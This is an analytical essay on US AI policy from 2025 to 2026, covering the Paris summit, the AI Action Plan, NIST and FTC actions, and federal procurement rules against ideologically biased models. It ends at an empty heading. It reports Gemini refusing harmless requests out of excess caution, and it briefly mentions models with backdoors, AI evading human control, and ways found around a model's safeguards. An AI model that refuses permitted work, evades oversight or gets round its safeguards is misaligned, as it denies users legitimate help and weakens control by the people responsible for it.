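As evidence of social agendas in AI, Vance cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American World War I soldiers as women. He called the episode ridiculous and concluded from it that American AI must be free from ideological bias and never restrict free speech.

Vance's example is some evidence of ideological bias, since it suggests that a developer's choices can override historical fact in what a product shows its users. It gives much less support to a conclusion about safety rules. Vance did not identify any rule, on safety or anything else, that had required the pictures. A duty to report training runs, or to disclose the results of tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, would not have changed them.

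Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and they can use similar training to shape how a model handles race or history. A regulator with power over answers about weapons might therefore start regulating answers about race or history, especially under a law with vague words like "harmful" or "misleading". That is a good reason to write safety rules narrowly, but not a reason to oppose rules that require only testing and disclosure. If anything, the episode is a reason to test models, since a few ordinary requests for historical pictures would have exposed the fault before release.

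The example, a false picture of George Washington, also has little to do with the fairness agenda. Such a picture misinforms the person who asked for it, while the agenda aims to prevent harms such as a biased lending model denying somebody a loan. Vance offered no evidence that attempts to prevent those harms had gone wrong.

### The declaration

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French presidency released that day. The signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, a good future for workers, sustainability, and international cooperation. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks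 or loss of control. They did not mention discrimination by name either, although they called for "global reflection" on subjects including human rights and gender equality. The practical measures were modest, such as a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use.

News reports differ on how many signed. The Élysée's first release has 73 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice and 15 entries are organizations, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face, which leaves 57 countries. A list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia and drops all the organizations except the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 58 countries and 60 signatories. China is on both lists.

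The British government explained its refusal the same day, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). It denied following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Tasioulas and colleagues thought that Britain was partly aligning itself with Washington. But a few days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its explanation, so both motives may have played a part.

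The American government gave no official explanation for its refusal to sign the declaration, as Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, and the Law Gazette both note. CSIS reports that it objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, presents the objection to diversity language as wide speculation, so it deserves some caution. If the reports are right, the United States refused because the text said too much about inclusion, whereas Britain wanted more about security. The American refusal would then be evidence of hostility to language associated with the fairness agenda, but hardly evidence about the catastrophic-risk agenda, because the declaration contained almost nothing on that subject.

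The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, had also urged countries not to sign, but because it thought the text vague and unambitious. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, saw what disappointed the institute as a reason for the United States to sign. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he made a version of the distraction argument, saying that existential risk had always drawn attention from real dangers and that an American signature could have helped to push it aside for good.

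His list of real dangers, however, includes amateurs developing biological weapons and AI that gives attackers new cyber capabilities, both of which are central to the catastrophic-risk agenda. He mainly disputed fears about loss of control. He also wrote that it would be "unfortunate" if governments downgraded bias along with existential risk.

### Supporters and critics

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, praised Vance for defending "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers should be free to try new things without prior approval. It described Biden's approach as "fear-based" and quoted his administration's warnings that algorithmic systems could be "unsafe, ineffective, or biased". An accelerationist can consistently reject both the safety and bias agendas on these grounds, since either can lead governments to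 treat AI as a danger first. R Street also argued that heavy regulation of Western companies would leave the market to autocratic states. This is a serious argument against rules that slow a whole industry, but it has less force against Biden's reporting duty, and R Street did not estimate what his rules had cost.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, took a similar view. Its policy director for technology, Michael Richards (2025), called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and asked for a risk-based approach that would rely mostly on existing laws. He saw the removal of "safety" from the British institute's name as a sign that other nations were reframing the debate. But the institute kept much of its work, at least on catastrophic risk. MacCarthy notes that the British government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications,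 including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Some developers welcomed the change of subject. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Tech Brew (2025) that people had framed open-source AI as a risk a year earlier, but that world leaders were now recognizing openness as essential to safety and competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and predicted on the *Hard Fork* podcast that some people there were "going to look like fools" in retrospect (quoted in Reece, 2025). In its statement, Anthropic agreed with Vance that AI offered enormous benefits and that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states. It expected AI systems to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. But unlike Vance, it concluded that governments had to move faster on safety, because a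 technology that powerful could do equally great harm.

Safety researchers were harsher. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes Bengio as writing that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said there could be no innovation without safety, directly challenging the contrast between the two on which Vance had built his speech. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, called the speech "suicidal" but hoped Vance would change his mind, as Vance had done before when the facts changed. Brundage was pleased by the passage on theft and misuse, and thought security might retain bipartisan support after safety had gained a bad reputation.

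People who worried more about present harms were also unhappy with the summit. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research, told Davies that the declaration did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". He wanted "action" to include repairing the damage AI had already done as well as pursuing growth.

European leaders accepted much of what Vance had said about red tape. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after him, though he did not stay to listen. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she promised to cut bureaucracy and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. But she also said that AI "has to be safe" and that safety was in the interest of business. She defended the EU's AI Act by saying that it gave companies one set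 of safety rules instead of 27 national ones, which could lower their costs.

*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Macron also favored less red tape but argued that without regulation people might reject AI as unreliable. Vance had considered only how rules burden the companies that build AI, not how they might make others more willing to use it. The Commission was nonetheless moving toward fewer rules, and that same month it abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which American businesses had criticized.

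## The AI Action Plan: what it removed and what it kept

In Paris, Vance argued for putting AI safety second but did not name a safety policy he wanted to end. The White House was more specific on July 23, 2025, when it published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14179. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarizes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

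The innovation pillar covers deregulation, research, job training and the government's own use of AI. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The diplomacy pillar covers exports of American AI and controls on chip sales to rivals. It also covers biosecurity and testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, two subjects that readers might not expect to find there.

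The White House put the number of recommended actions at over 90, according to the law firm Katten. *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, counts 103. The total depends on how actions are counted, and one action, on keeping national-security evaluations up to date, appears word for word under two headings.

The plan's objective is "to articulate policy recommendations", according to its introduction, which Chiang reproduces on a personal website. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out that the plan is not an executive order. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed it. They held the three posts that Trump had assigned in January to review Biden's AI policies. The plan imposed no duties on companies and gave agencies no new powers. Agencies have to carry out the recommendations under existing law, and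 some of the work needs money from Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, treated one of the plan's recommendations as an instruction. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says the plan "requires" the agency to review its past cases. On ideological bias, Trump supplemented the plan's recommendation with an order on government purchases of AI, which he signed the day the plan came out.

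### The recommendations on fairness, regulation and severe risk

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text of all three pillars. Most of the recommendations have little to do with either agenda. The main ones that do are these:

| Group | Recommended action | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from the fairness agenda | Remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's risk framework | NIST |
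| | Contract only with language-model developers who keep their systems "free from top-down ideological bias" | none named |
| | Promote "American values" in international bodies, some of which had backed codes with "cultural agendas" | State and Commerce departments |
| Cut from regulation generally | Ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI | White House science office |
| | Revise or repeal rules and guidance that "unnecessarily hinder" AI | OMB |
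| | Review FTC investigations begun under Biden, and change or cancel past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation" | none named |
| | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal AI money | OMB |
| Kept or added on severe risk | Test frontier models for national-security risks, together with their developers | Commerce Department's testing center |
| | Test rivals' models for backdoors and other malicious behavior | the same center |
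| | Fund research on interpretability, control and robustness | Pentagon research agency DARPA |
| | Make federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers | none named |
| | Help DNA suppliers share data to catch fraudulent or malicious customers | White House science office |
| | Prepare for AI failures and attacks in existing incident-response plans | NIST and others |

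The testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department had given Biden's AI Safety Institute that name a few weeks earlier.

The procurement rule does not quite fit its place in the table, because ideological bias is different from unequal treatment of people. But the White House grouped the rule with the NIST revision under the same heading, as a protection for "free speech and American values". In both, it treated fairness as something that officials and developers had inserted into AI, and proposed removing it.

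### Were both agendas rejected equally?

None of the plan's roughly one hundred recommendations addresses AI that discriminates in hiring, lending or policing. The closest is a request that NIST help agencies evaluate AI systems "for compliance with existing law", with a suggestion that regulators explore such evaluations over time. Civil-rights statutes are existing law, so an official could cite this passage to justify testing a hiring tool for discrimination, though the White House did not mention that use.

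The plan addressed some harms that AI already causes. It recommended retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and proposed guidance for courts on fabricated evidence. It omitted discrimination, but not for lack of space, since it included a study of a possible program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands.

The AI Action Plan gave much more attention to severe risk. In it, the White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Biden's order had included both dangers and a third, AI evading human control, which the White House left off its list. The plan mentions "malicious behavior" by AI systems only in connection with models from adversaries.

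The research program partly makes up for that. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, control research seeks to limit what a model can do, and robustness research makes models harder to trick. All three are central to the work of people who fear losing control of AI. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, but it justified the research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". It argued similarly for testing American frontier models, saying that their risks are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

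One could therefore object that the White House had not kept the catastrophic-risk agenda, and had only borrowed some of its methods for the competition with China. This objection matters less for the tests themselves, because a test of whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen has the same result whatever the tester's motive. It matters more for the decision that follows if the model can do so, which is whether the developer may release it. The plan leaves that decision to the developer, as Biden's order did.

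The larger break with Biden was over whether developers must cooperate. Biden made reporting mandatory, whereas the Action Plan has CAISI evaluate models "in partnership with" developers, who can decline. The White House listed the revocation of Biden's order among its achievements because the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which implies that it objected mainly to rules that might have come next.

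The plan rejected the fairness agenda more fully than the severe-risk agenda. The administration gave up a compulsory instrument on severe risk but kept the subject, whereas it sought to remove fairness as a subject even from NIST's voluntary framework. Deregulation cannot explain that change, because deleting a passage from a voluntary framework relieves no company of any legal obligation.

Biosecurity is the clearest exception to the plan's general opposition to rules. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and they can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Under a 2024 framework, federally funded researchers already had to use suppliers that attested to screening. The White House asked for stricter rules, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" and a way to share data about suspicious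 customers. The requirement would still apply only to institutions that receive federal research money. A private buyer could look for a supplier that does not screen, unless suppliers found it simpler to screen everyone.

### Supporters, critics and a rival plan

Industry was mostly pleased. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" and liked its focus on the benefits of AI, in a statement of support archived by the American Presidency Project. The Business Roundtable, a lobby of large companies' chief executives, praised the passages on infrastructure, permits and workforce development. The chip designer Arm expected faster construction of data centers. Meta welcomed the support for investment, and IBM's chief executive applauded the plan's priority on open innovation, according to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies,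 researchers and advocacy groups.

Partnership on AI noted that the White House still supported evaluations and basic science, but thought it unclear how agencies would carry out many of the plan's recommendations. Some people who worried about catastrophe were pleasantly surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had called Vance's Paris speech "suicidal", titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". Anthropic welcomed the support for interpretability research and for federal testing of frontier models, though it still wanted the government to require transparency from developers. Mowshowitz and Anthropic had both objected to the Paris summit five months earlier, so their approval is some evidence that the plan was more favorable to efforts to reduce catastrophic risk than Vance's speech had been.

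On July 22, the day before the plan's release, more than 90 organizations, including civil-rights, labor and consumer groups, launched a People's AI Action Plan in opposition to the federal one. Common Dreams reported that they included New Disabled South, the racial-justice group Color of Change and the union National Nurses United. MLex's *Consumer protection, tech groups launch their own AI action plan* (2025) also lists the Writers Guild of America East. The number of supporters later passed 130, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025).

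New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the coalition's four aims as "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all", which are broad enough that many supporters of the White House plan could have endorsed them. The advocacy group Public Citizen was more concrete in its statement for the launch. It said that governments mostly use AI in coercive settings such as immigration and policing, where they routinely violate people's rights, and that the affected communities should decide how to use AI and whether to use some systems at all. Giving communities that choice would go well beyond Biden's rules, which required agencies to test such systems but left the decision to use them to the agencies.

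Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the research group AI Now Institute, said that the White House plan was "written by Big Tech interests". They had reason to suspect heavy lobbying, since eight of the largest technology companies had spent a combined $36 million on it in 2025, according to a count by the nonprofit Issue One that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes. This spending is evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but not of who wrote a given recommendation. Industry pressure is a plausible source for the items on permits and FTC cases, but a less obvious one for stricter screening of DNA orders or the deletion of DEI from a voluntary guide, which saves companies little.

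The launch came too early to be a response to the text. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a member of the coalition, published *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) on the day the plan was released, which makes it better evidence of how critics reacted. EPIC accused the administration of ignoring "numerous well-documented harms to people and the environment". It also saw the passage on state funding as a partial return of a moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just voted down 99–1. The first complaint is accurate about discrimination and the environment. Pillar II proposes to speed up environmental permits and contains no measures aimed at reducing the damage that data centers do.

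### NIST's unfinished revision

By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan, NIST had not published a revised version of its framework. The framework's page on NIST's resource site, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still carried a notice in August 2026 that a revised version was "in progress". The revision should have been one of the easier recommendations to carry out, since NIST owns the document. The 2023 wording remains in place, and companies can still download and use it.

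The obvious candidate for removal is a heading on how organizations should govern AI, which NIST still displayed in July 2026. Under it, organizations should prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage the risks of AI. The heading concerns who makes decisions in an organization and does not call for testing systems for unequal treatment.

Beyond that heading, the instruction is ambiguous. In its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST warns that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it counts fairness among the traits of a trustworthy system. If these passages count as references to DEI, NIST would have to remove the fairness agenda from its main guide to AI risk; otherwise, it could delete a few phrases and keep the advice on biased systems. The summary lists the environment and the planet among the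 things AI can harm but never mentions misinformation or climate change, so a literal edit would hardly change it.

NIST's notices repeat the White House's instruction without settling this. The delay could mean that the agency is preparing more than a few deletions. NIST took 18 months to write the original, with contributions from more than 240 organizations, and a similar consultation now would be slow. The delay could also mean that the task has low priority. NIST had already planned a formal review by 2028, so it may prefer to make the changes then. The new version number should give a clue, because NIST uses a two-number system to distinguish major changes from minor ones. Version 1.1 would suggest modest edits.

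NIST has kept adding to the framework, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a companion guide on AI in critical infrastructure. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new term in its title and a revision date of September 30, the day after the order. The page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

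### The FTC and the Rytr case

The FTC acted on the plan's recommendation on December 22, 2025, when it cancelled an order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. The legal blog Inside Privacy called this the first FTC action to implement the plan. The agency had brought the case in September 2024 as part of a campaign against deceptive uses of AI. Rytr's tool offered to write customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that it could produce unlimited reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled in December 2024 by agreeing to stop offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

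In the 2025 decision, the FTC examined both legal theories behind the complaint. The first was that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. Courts have accepted that theory in at least three situations: when a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, when the product is inherently deceptive, and when the supplier knows or should know that a customer will use it to break the law. The FTC found that the alleged facts fit none of these. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of an unlawful use.

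The second theory was unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC said its own complaint had not shown an injury. It also rejected the claim that the service had almost no legitimate use, partly because the complaint described a tool that could quickly produce "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews". That is weak evidence of a benefit, since somebody writing fake reviews would want the same thing, so the missing injury is the stronger ground.

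The FTC found no violation, so it concluded that the order protected nobody and that any burden it placed on innovation was undue. This reasoning depended little on the plan. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, had made the same legal argument in a dissent when the agency brought the case, ten months before the White House published the plan. He wrote that the agency's theory would condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers.

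The decision leaves open how the FTC would treat an order that was based on a clear violation but burdened an AI company. Such a case would show whether the administration is willing to give up consumer protection for innovation. The FTC said it would still hold companies accountable when they use AI to break the law or deceive customers about what their AI can do, and cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay as an example. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) describes the change more starkly, as cancelling a ban on services that had likely helped users write false or misleading reviews.

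The Rytr case belongs to the general campaign against regulation, since Rytr's tool had nothing to do with discrimination or catastrophic risk. It shows that the administration's deregulation of AI went beyond AI safety and AI bias.

### Progress on severe risk

By August 27, 2026, the administration had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54, and begun work on another nine, according to the Wilson Center. The center could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence, though agencies may have acted on some of them, particularly where the work is secret. It found that agencies did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document or starting a program. For example, the White House science office asked the public within two months which rules hinder AI.

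CAISI had also published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The auditors saw these as signs of a working evaluation program, though they could not tell how other agencies used the findings. The three publications are better evidence of action on the plan's interest in foreign AI than on its promise to test American frontier models with their developers. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for that testing in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

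NIST also started work on incident response. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants on attacks against AI systems and on harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The last category partly overlaps with evasion of human control, which the White House dropped from its list of risks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced the resulting report and cited the Action Plan as the motive. The agency now plans to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources for model developers. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported in July that NIST had also built a platform that grades models in selected areas using data their developers have not seen.

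The least public progress has been on biosecurity, where the White House had asked for the most. The Wilson Center's audit found no new enforceable government-wide rule and no system for DNA suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The 2024 framework still applies, including the voluntary attestations that the White House had wanted to replace. The audit does not cover the DARPA program on interpretability and control, so that program's progress is harder to judge.

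By the plan's first anniversary, events had made its voluntary approach look incomplete. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) credited the plan with foresight about national security but judged that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered from that policy document". In June 2026, for instance, the administration temporarily used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around the model's safeguards. The plan had recommended export controls on chipmaking equipment but not on American companies' models.

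## The order against "woke AI" and how neutrality is tested

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which turned the AI Action Plan's recommendation on ideological bias into an instruction. The order covers large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market, and he limited the order to models that agencies buy.

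### What Trump meant by "woke"

Trump called DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", a phrase more familiar from the catastrophic-risk agenda. He defined DEI in AI as including four things:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex;
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races or sexes;
- incorporating concepts like "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism";
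- discriminating by race or sex.

Almost any buyer would want a vendor to fix distorted facts, and supporters of the fairness agenda also oppose discrimination by race or sex. The list of concepts is harder to apply. A model could incorporate the idea of systemic racism by asserting that it explains a wage gap, or just by telling a student what sociologists mean by the term. Trump did not distinguish between these uses, though a model that could not explain the term would fail to give the truthful answers he wanted.

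He then cited three failures without naming the models. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third had asserted that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. All three match complaints that users posted about Google's Gemini in February 2024. They are good evidence that Gemini had faults seventeen months before the order, but they don't establish that the models agencies were buying in 2025 had the same faults.

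On February 22, 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after introducing it. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as historical scenes. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google brought back pictures of people that August with a newer image generator, at first for paying users.

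Trump blamed the false pictures on training that put "DEI requirements" ahead of accuracy. Raghavan said Google had deliberately tuned for diversity but had not meant to sacrifice accuracy. He had an obvious interest in calling the result a mistake, but his explanation is still more plausible than Trump's, since the pictures of black popes embarrassed Google and brought it no benefit.

Two of Trump's three examples were about images, but his order defines an LLM as a model that generates natural-language responses. The order therefore doesn't directly require an agency buying a separate image generator to check it for the first fault Trump described.

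### The two principles and the disclosure route

Agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicate uncertainty when reliable evidence is incomplete or conflicting. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them.

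This exception gives vendors another way to comply with the neutrality principle. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget to let them disclose any ideological judgments, for example in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. A company that instructed its model to favor labor unions could publish the instruction and argue that it had complied. An official could reply that the model was still not neutral or nonpartisan, which the principle requires without exception, and the order does not settle who would be right.

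The word "intentionally" narrows the rule further. Michigan Public (2025) reported on the day of the signing that some studies had found left-leaning answers from popular chatbots, but that AI scholars saw no proof that any major chatbot had been designed to give them. A slant can come from a model's training text or from the way a user frames a question. If the scholars are right, a ban on intentional slant would apply to very little, and agencies would have to rely on the broader requirement of neutrality.

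### From guidance to a cancelled contract

Trump gave the budget office 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued it three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", so it names no particular ideology. It requires agencies to include the principles in every new contract for an LLM and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

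An agency must ask each vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three. If an agency wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, it can ask about system prompts, safety filters and changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. It can also ask for the results of tests for political bias, but it does not have to, and Vought set no score that a model must reach. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates the memo when it reports that Vought directed vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

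Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, and its employees report that the chatbot keeps adding criticism of one party to its answers. The contract should already identify the neutrality terms as material, meaning that the vendor's eligibility and payment depend on them. The agency tells the vendor to correct the fault, and Trump's order gives the vendor a "reasonable period to cure" it. If the vendor does not, the agency can end the contract for default and charge the vendor the cost of taking the system out of service. Vought tied termination to a vendor's refusal to take corrective action, so a vendor should not lose a contract over an occasional slanted answer.

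Agencies must revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending them. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, called this a "massive loophole" because most leading developers already had federal contracts. She also objected that vendors evaluate their own models and that the memo does not say how detailed a model card must be. Her complaint that users' reports go only to the vendor is less accurate, since Vought also told agencies to create their own procedures for reporting violations.

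Trump had asked for exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. Vought excluded those systems entirely, though he encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. The Pentagon nonetheless defined responsible AI partly as AI free from ideological "tuning" in its January 2026 AI strategy, LexBlog reports. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the department also planned contract terms permitting "any lawful use" of a model.

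The strategy thus criticized both slanted answers and developers' limits on how customers use their models, and some of those limits exist for safety. The commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticizes the strategy for making "model objectivity" a main standard for purchases without defining it.

### What agencies have asked for since

The Department of Energy went further than Vought required. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated May 8, includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The clause requires contractors to test their models for bias, share summary results on request, and confirm every year that they still comply. It does not apply to the contractors that manage the department's facilities, because officials were still working out how the policy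 should apply to research.

The department's clause requires contractors to look for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias". The demographic part is surprising because the budget office had dropped agencies' duty to compare demographic groups a year earlier, and the department reintroduced a related test while carrying out an order against "woke" AI. The new duty is narrower, since it concerns an AI system's outputs and not, for example, which claimants lose their benefits. But it shows that officials can read the order as compatible with part of the fairness agenda.

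The General Services Administration (GSA) has more influence than any single department because other agencies buy technology through contracts it negotiates. It published a draft AI contract clause on March 6, 2026 and a revised draft on June 17, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). At the end of September it issued the final version as a deviation from its regulations. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

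The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone further than Trump's order by banning intentional partisan judgments even when users could find out about them. It would also have forbidden AI systems to refuse government requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", a phrase broad enough to include a developer's own safety rules. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that by June GSA had withdrawn the broad license containing that provision.

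Companies sent GSA more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many contractors resell or build on another company's model, and a contractors' association told GSA that these contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells data-analysis platforms to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The company considered it irrational to hold a platform responsible for how another company's probabilistic system behaves.

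GSA then removed most of the language on neutrality (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The table compares GSA's first and last versions with the Energy Department's clause.

| | GSA draft, March 2026 | Energy Department, May 2026 | GSA final clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the model | truthful, neutral and nonpartisan | factual, and not systematically favoring a party, ideology or viewpoint by default | accurate and objective |
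| What the contractor owes | "commercial efforts" | compliance as a condition of payment | "reasonable efforts" |
| Who tests for bias | the government, with its own benchmarks | the contractor, with test suites the government approves | the government, with automated assessments |
| Steps short of termination | suspending use until the contractor fixes the problem | written notice and time to cure, then withheld payment or suspended functions | suspending use at any time |
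| Decommissioning costs | contractor pays reasonable costs | not mentioned | contractor pays up to 25 percent of the affected order |

The cap on costs weakens the penalty that Trump devised, so the main deterrent is losing the government as a customer. On an order worth $2 million, a vendor would owe at most $500,000. In some of the best-known AI deals, companies have offered their models at token prices to win federal users. Hickok notes that Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for 42 cents per agency. If the final clause applied to an order at that price, xAI would owe at most about ten cents.

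GSA's final clause also requires a contractor to report within seven days any material change that increases bias or weakens a model's safety guardrails. This treats weaker guardrails as a problem for the buyer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the campaign against "woke AI" was also a campaign against AI safety.

The Pentagon issued its own templates on October 20, 2026, more than seven months after Vought's deadline for new procedures. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory under the Pentagon's memo, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to its purchases. The attachments include standard wording listing the documents vendors must supply.

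Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had not imposed any. Neither Will's reports on the GSA clause nor Harper's on the Pentagon's templates mention a contract that an agency has refused or ended under the order. This is only moderate evidence that no agency has done so, since agencies rarely explain why they passed over a vendor. The Pentagon did blacklist Anthropic, but that dispute was about limits on military use. A judge struck down the blacklisting in August 2026, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

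Grok is the most revealing case. A coalition that included Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned the budget office that buying Grok violated the order. The coalition cited answers alleging a "white genocide" in South Africa and others repeating Holocaust denial talking points. Those answers seem to fail the truth-seeking principle at least as badly as a picture of a black pope does. Yet the administration kept expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. Hickok was a party to the complaint, and the government may use a version of Grok that behaves differently. Still, if the administration wanted to apply the order evenly, it had good reason to investigate and publish its findings.

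### How to test for political slant

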